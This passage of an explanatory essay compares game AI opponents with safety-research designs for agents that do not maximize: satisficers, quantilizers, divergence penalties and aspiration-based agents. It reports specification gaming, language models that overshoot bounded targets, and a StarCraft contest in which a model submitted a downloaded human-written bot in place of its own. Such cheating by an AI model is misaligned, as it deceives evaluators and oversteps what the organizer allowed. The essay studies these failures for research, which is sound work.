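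A studio could include fairness in the objective. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (Li, Qu and Xu, 2026) proposes a system that optimizes for fair matches and balanced results. Such an objective would not measure whether people enjoy the game, but it would count any loss of fairness against the program, even when that loss added a few minutes of play.

### How to tell the two aims apart

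The simplest way to improve these experiments would be to survey a random sample of players from both groups. The system is probably serving players if those with the tuned game play more and rate that time at least as highly as the other group does. It probably isn't if they play more but enjoy it less, or say a week later that they wish they had stopped sooner.

A studio could also explain the system to some players and let them turn it off. This would show whether they want it once they understand it, though someone who feels unable to stop might leave it on, so it would help to offer a daily time limit too. If tuning makes people play longer and makes more of them ask for a limit, the extra time is hard to count as a benefit.

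The company's own records could show what the program does when the two aims conflict. EA's, for instance, would show whether players near the end of the game got harder boards than players earlier in the game with the same win-loss record.

Another clue to a system's purpose is who gets the easiest boards. In the publisher's experiment, players who had been stuck on a level for a long time responded to easier boards by playing more than average, but they brought in the least extra revenue. Players who had already bought something brought in more than twice the average extra revenue. A system meant to relieve frustration would therefore give its easiest boards to stuck players, while one tuned for spending would give them to buyers.

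## How do game opponents compare with formal designs for agents that do not maximize?

EA's tuning program picked whichever puzzle board would bring the most rounds, which near the end of the game could mean making people fail. AI safety researchers worry about the same thing in more powerful programs. People seldom write down everything they want, so a program that maximizes a score may do so in a way nobody intended, which researchers call *specification gaming*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an example from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. A program trained to score highly drove in a small circle to keep hitting the same boost and never finished the race.

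Designers can keep correcting the score an agent pursues, or they can build an agent that does not try to maximize it. Researchers have proposed several such agents, and game programmers have built something similar to each, usually for other reasons.

| Design | How it chooses | Closest technique in games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisficer | Accepts any action that should reach a set level | Barring bad moves and choosing among the rest |
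| Quantilizer | Picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour | Choosing at random among good moves, weighted by how often people play them |
| Penalty for straying | Trades a high score against staying close to what people do | Go programs that search for moves typical of a given rank |
| Aspiration-based agent | Keeps the expected result within a chosen range | Aiming for a near draw |

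### Satisficers and the problem of means

A *satisficer* accepts any action that it expects to produce a good enough result. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that real agents settle for an adequate plan because they have too little time, information and computing power to find the best one. Safety researchers instead like the idea because an agent that doesn't need the highest possible score has less reason to do something extreme to get it.

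The Go programs that discarded poor moves before choosing at random were partly satisficers, although they compared each move with the best one available. A pure satisficer accepts any move that meets a fixed threshold, such as a 40 percent chance of winning. When it is far ahead, it will therefore accept almost any move, including an obvious blunder.

A threshold also doesn't limit how the agent reaches it. Suppose a computer driver has to finish within five seconds of the player. It could drive well, or ram the player into the wall at every corner. Both plans meet the threshold, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer the first. Sophy's developers had to address this problem separately, by penalizing collisions.

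*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the more serious objection that a satisficer might build a maximizing agent to do its work, because maximizing is a very effective way to get past a threshold.

A defender can reply that a satisficer has no reason to prefer extreme plans either. Its safety then depends entirely on how it chooses among the acceptable ones. If it takes the first plan its search finds, whether anyone gets rammed depends on the order of the search. If it picks at random, the result depends on how many of the acceptable plans are harmful.

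### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in a 2016 paper. A *quantilizer* starts from a record or model of ordinary behaviour, such as how often people choose each move. It ranks the moves by expected score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of ordinary play. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often people choose it.

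Suppose a game contains an exploit, a flaw that lets a player win easily but ruins the game for the other player, and people use it once in 1,000 moves. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer chooses as follows.

| Move | Expected score | Ordinary player | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Brilliant move | 80 | 0.9% | 9% | 0% |
| Strong move | 70 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
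| Average move | 50 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer averages about 71 points, compared with 52 for an ordinary player. It uses the exploit once in 100 moves, while the maximizing agent uses it every time.

The general guarantee takes only two steps. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that an ordinary player chooses action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by $q$, so its probability of choosing any action, $Q(a)$, is at most $p(a)/q$. Its expected harm is therefore

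$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary play. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm as an ordinary player, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The proof works for any $c$, so nobody has to list the possible harms beforehand. Among all rules that never make an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as usual, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected score, because it makes the best actions as likely as that limit allows.

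Quantilization partly answers the objection that a satisficer might hand its work to a maximizing agent. If people almost never do that, a quantilizer will rarely do it either, no matter how well doing so would score.

A studio could build a rough quantilizer from the chess programs it already has. A model that imitates human players could sample ten moves, and a strong program could pick the best one. A move that people play once in 1,000 turns will be among the ten about one time in 100, so the program can't play it more often than that.

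### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour it starts from is. A 0.1-quantilizer is limited to ten times the expected crash rate of that behaviour. If people cause a crash at one corner in five, the limit is two crashes per corner, so the quantilizer may crash at every corner and still meet its guarantee.

The tenfold limit also weakens quickly over a series of choices. Suppose a harmful trick needs two unusual moves in a row, each of which people play once in 1,000 turns. If people choose the moves independently, they will use the trick about one time in a million. A program that quantilizes each turn separately may play each move one time in 100, and so use the trick one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as people do. Over a game of 40 moves, the same calculation gives a limit of $10^{40}$ times, which is too high to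 be useful. To keep the factor of ten, the program has to rank whole games, or whole ways of playing, and choose among the best tenth.

Finally, the proof assumes that any effects missing from the score are harmful. Suppose instead that ordinary actions have large effects missing from the score, half of them good and half bad, which cancel out on average. A quantilizer may happen to favour actions with the bad effects, so that they no longer cancel out. MIRI lists repeated games and actions with very large effects among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

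The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether the design is worthwhile, arguing that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than a plain model of human behaviour also makes it more dangerous, and that quantilizing takes a lot of computing. A studio would face the same trade-off. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the opponent stronger, but the opponent then needs about 100 draws per move instead of 10 and may use the exploit ten times as often.

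Carey tested quantilizers in simulation on two standard robot-control tasks and one Atari game. In each, the program's score differed from what a designer would want.

| Task | What the program's score measured | What the designer wanted | What the maximizing program did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | How far right the car was | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
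| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leaned forward | Travel far without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Many points, without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People provided between 380 and 3,835 recordings of play for each task. Carey ranked whole recordings by the faulty score and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked ones. In all three tasks, the resulting quantilizers did better than the maximizing program at what the designer wanted.

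The quantilizers had less success against a network that imitated all the recordings. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from copying people, and the ranking added little. The guarantee held only in Video Pinball, where it did not produce the best result. A trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the proof, so it can do worse than the proof allows.

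### Why a penalty is weaker than a limit

Programmers can also let an agent pursue a high score but charge it for behaving differently from people. A standard measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ and $p(a)$ is the probability that a person does. $D$ is zero if the two always match, and it grows when the agent often does things that people rarely do.

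A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can never have a $D$ above $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. But an agent with a $D$ of 2.3 can exceed the quantilizer's limit on individual moves, because $D$ is an average. Such an agent could use the exploit on 43 percent of its moves and play exactly like a person the rest of the time, whereas the quantilizer could use it on at most 1 percent.

A penalty constrains the agent even less, because the agent will still use an exploit that gains more points than the penalty subtracts. Carey found that the published methods for combining imitation with a score all used a weighted sum of the two, and showed that such methods can do arbitrarily badly when the score is wrong.

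Game programmers have used both soft penalties and firm limits. Chen and colleagues' Go program searches for strong moves but disfavours those that don't fit the rank it is imitating. Ikeda and Viennot's gentle Go program forbids a move that damages its own position unless strong players would choose it often enough. This rule is closer to a quantilizer's limit, but it is meant to keep the program from losing in a way that looks odd.

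### Aiming for a target without chasing it

An opponent that aims for a near draw has a target instead of a threshold. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed the formal version, the *aspiration-based agent*. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning method that keeps the expected result inside a range the user chooses.

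The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected results it could reach from each situation. It can then choose almost any action, as long as it balances that action with another when necessary. Suppose a computer opponent's target is for the player to finish two points ahead on average. If the opponent holds back now, it can still steer the player's expected result to anywhere from four to ten points ahead. If it attacks, the range is from six points behind to level. The closest it can get to the target is four points ahead after holding back and level after attacking, so it chooses each action half the time, which gives an average of exactly two. It then keeps the new target, four or zero, for the rest of the game.

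The agent treats luck in a similar way. If its target lies 30 percent of the way from the worst reachable result to the best, the target stays 30 percent of the way along the new range after a chance event, so a player who gets a lucky break keeps some of the benefit. A rubber-banded car would instead adjust its speed to restore the original gap. Cutting and colleagues warned that an opponent that hits its target too accurately hides a player's improvement, and this design would hide less of it. But if the player is consistently better than the agent's model predicts, the average result will no longer match the target.

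Because the range applies to the average, an agent could meet a target of zero by crushing the player in half its games and losing badly in the rest. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the results vary less. The method also accepts targets for several measures at once, so a studio could set a win rate between 45 and 55 percent, an average margin near zero, and at most a 5 percent chance of an obvious blunder. Adding a win-rate target would have helped in Cutting and colleagues' balanced condition, where the opponent came very close to the right margin but beat most of its players.

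A common objection to this kind of design is that an agent can pursue a target as hard as it would pursue a maximum. Dima and colleagues give the example of an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. An agent that instead tried to be as sure as possible that it had exactly ten might count them all day and then hire someone to guard them, because it could always be slightly more certain. Racing games have a milder version of the problem. A rubber-banded car tries to maintain its distance from the player at whatever speed that takes, and players notice the impossible driving.

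An aspiration-based agent gets no credit for extra certainty. Once its expected result is in the target range, it can choose between actions on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing partly at random, staying close to what people do, or avoiding situations in which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, since that would bring back the original problem.

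This freedom disappears when only the highest reachable result meets the user's target, because the agent then has to maximize. The agent also needs to know the best and worst results it could achieve, much as Andrade and colleagues' fighter had to learn to fight well before it could choose how well to fight. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets its target, but this guarantee holds only if the agent's model of the world is right. They also report numerical experiments on how much calculation the method needs, but they did not test whether such agents behave more safely in practice.

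### Do language models stop at a target?

Large language models usually receive their goals in words, and none of these four rules controls how they choose. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether such models keep to a bounded goal over a long period. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each task, with 100 steps per run. After each step, the model received the current numbers and its reward, which fell if it overshot a target.

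| Task | What usually happened |
| --- | --- |
| Keep one measure near a target while it drifts at random | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two separate measures near their targets | Both often pushed one measure far too high, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much |
| Balance two goals, each worth less the more the model had of it | Both often put everything into one goal, but did much better after a hint to balance them |

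The models often did well for many steps before they failed, so they seem to have understood the task. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that once a model had gone wrong, it usually did not recover. One model took a larger amount at every step, even though more was already harmful.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these mistakes were not random, because the models drifted towards maximizing a single number. The post suggests that the way developers train models may be one cause. If a model can divide ten units between two goals and its reward is the plain sum, putting all ten into one goal scores as well as putting five into each. If the reward is the sum of the square roots, the even split scores 4.5, while putting all ten into one goal scores 3.2. A model trained mostly on plain sums might not learn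 to balance its goals.

Pihlakas and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. Language models tend to continue patterns in preceding text, so a model that has raised a number several times may go on raising it. This would look the same as maximizing, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The test is also little evidence of how often current models would fail, because both models tested are several generations old.

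*SimulCost* (2026), a newer benchmark, found a related problem in practical work: language models were bad at judging when to stop. The models chose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt used computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an acceptable result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although it had been told that every attempt would add to the total computing used. They also found cases where models stopped too soon and missed settings that needed less computing.

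### The bot that someone else wrote

In October 2026, a language model in a *StarCraft* contest showed what an agent may do when its aim is only to win. The contest, StarSkirmish, was created by Kai McPheeters and gives each model an hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*. The programs then fight one another and some programs written by people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that the model kept losing on October 2. Astra then downloaded Stardust, a highly rated bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code so that the copy would not contaminate it, and let the model continue. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) also covers the swap. The word "frustrated" in Kotzer's headline comes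 from a spectator's post. People could observe only that the model was losing and then replaced its program.

The swap offered a large gain. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports tests in which each model wrote five bots, with an hour for each. Astra's bots scored best overall but won only 7 percent of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. Kotzer does not say whether the model's instructions forbade copying, but an organizer testing how well a model writes bots obviously doesn't want it to submit someone else's.

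A satisficer might also have downloaded Stardust if its goal had been to win half its games and its own bot kept losing, since that would have been an easy way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer based on what human entrants do would probably have kept writing its own code. If one entrant in 1,000 submitted someone else's bot, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100. This assumes that the organizer had a good record of how people behave in such contests, and that the agent applied the rule to its whole plan instead of to each command.

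### Where the comparison breaks down

Computer opponents in games can act only inside the game. A soldier in *Halo* can shoot, hide or run away, but it can't replace itself with a better soldier from the internet. Its programmers know every action it can take, so they can check that a handicap covers all of them. Astra had access to a computer and a network, and it made the move that mattered outside *StarCraft*. Nobody can list everything such an agent might do, and a reliable record of ordinary behaviour to compare it with is much harder to collect.

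Most handicaps also limit an opponent's ability without changing its goal. If a programmer removes a guard's reaction delay, the guard will shoot at once. The unchanged goal is harmless in a game because the guard can't remove the delay itself. An agent that can write or download software may be able to get around a limit on its own ability, as Astra did by using Nielsen's work. MIRI has a similar worry that a satisficer could build a maximizing agent.

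Opponents that aim for a close result are better models for a safe agent, because greater ability doesn't necessarily make them more dangerous. But game developers find these opponents the hardest to build. Even in a board game with fixed rules, a program that aimed for zero lost more than two thirds of its games. Players also learned to exploit adaptive games by pretending to be weak. People who gain by looking needy could similarly exploit an agent that adjusts its efforts to what people seem to need.

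Studios can also recover from mistakes. If a fault appears in one game in 10,000, a studio that runs 30,000 automated games has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it misses the fault, players will complain and the studio can release a patch. MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is a share-trading program whose objective takes no account of whether it crashes the market. Its owners can't test it in 30,000 real markets first, and can't undo a crash with a patch. A method may work well in games only because of repeated testing, which is little help when even the first failure would do serious harm.

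### Playing with a much weaker mind

An adult playing tic-tac-toe with a small child can win or draw every time, but may lose on purpose to keep the child interested. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) use cases like this, including experts playing novices and people playing with animals, to imagine how a machine far more intelligent than people might play with them.

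Isaksen and colleagues sort such play into four kinds. In friendly games, both sides enjoy playing; in learning games, the stronger side teaches the weaker one; and in observational games, one side only watches. In domination games, the weaker side doesn't enjoy the game and may have no choice about playing. Their examples include bullfighting and a poker expert who takes as much money as possible from a beginner. Papaya's customers unknowingly played against a similar opponent.

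In the friendly case, the machine's goal "would not be to win but to provide optimal entertainment". That describes a commercial opponent well, but "optimal" makes it a maximizing goal again. The machine may hold back on the board while doing everything it can to keep the player entertained. Isaksen and colleagues warn that when play is meant to improve people, someone who lets a very persuasive machine shape their behaviour may no longer be able to tell their own values from the ones it has given them. They also point out that tickling a child starts as fun but can easily go too far, and that it may be hard to judge when.

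All of this is reasoning by analogy, and the comparison with parents is generous to programs. A parent usually loses on purpose because they care about the child, while a program holds back only if its designers built it to. The paper warns that intelligence alone would not make a machine care how people feel.

As an example, it describes a machine originally programmed to win as many games as possible, which "might force all living humans to constantly play games against it". A handicap would not prevent this, because even a machine that lost half its games could win more by making people play more. A machine that aimed to win half of the games people chose to start would have no reason to make anyone play.
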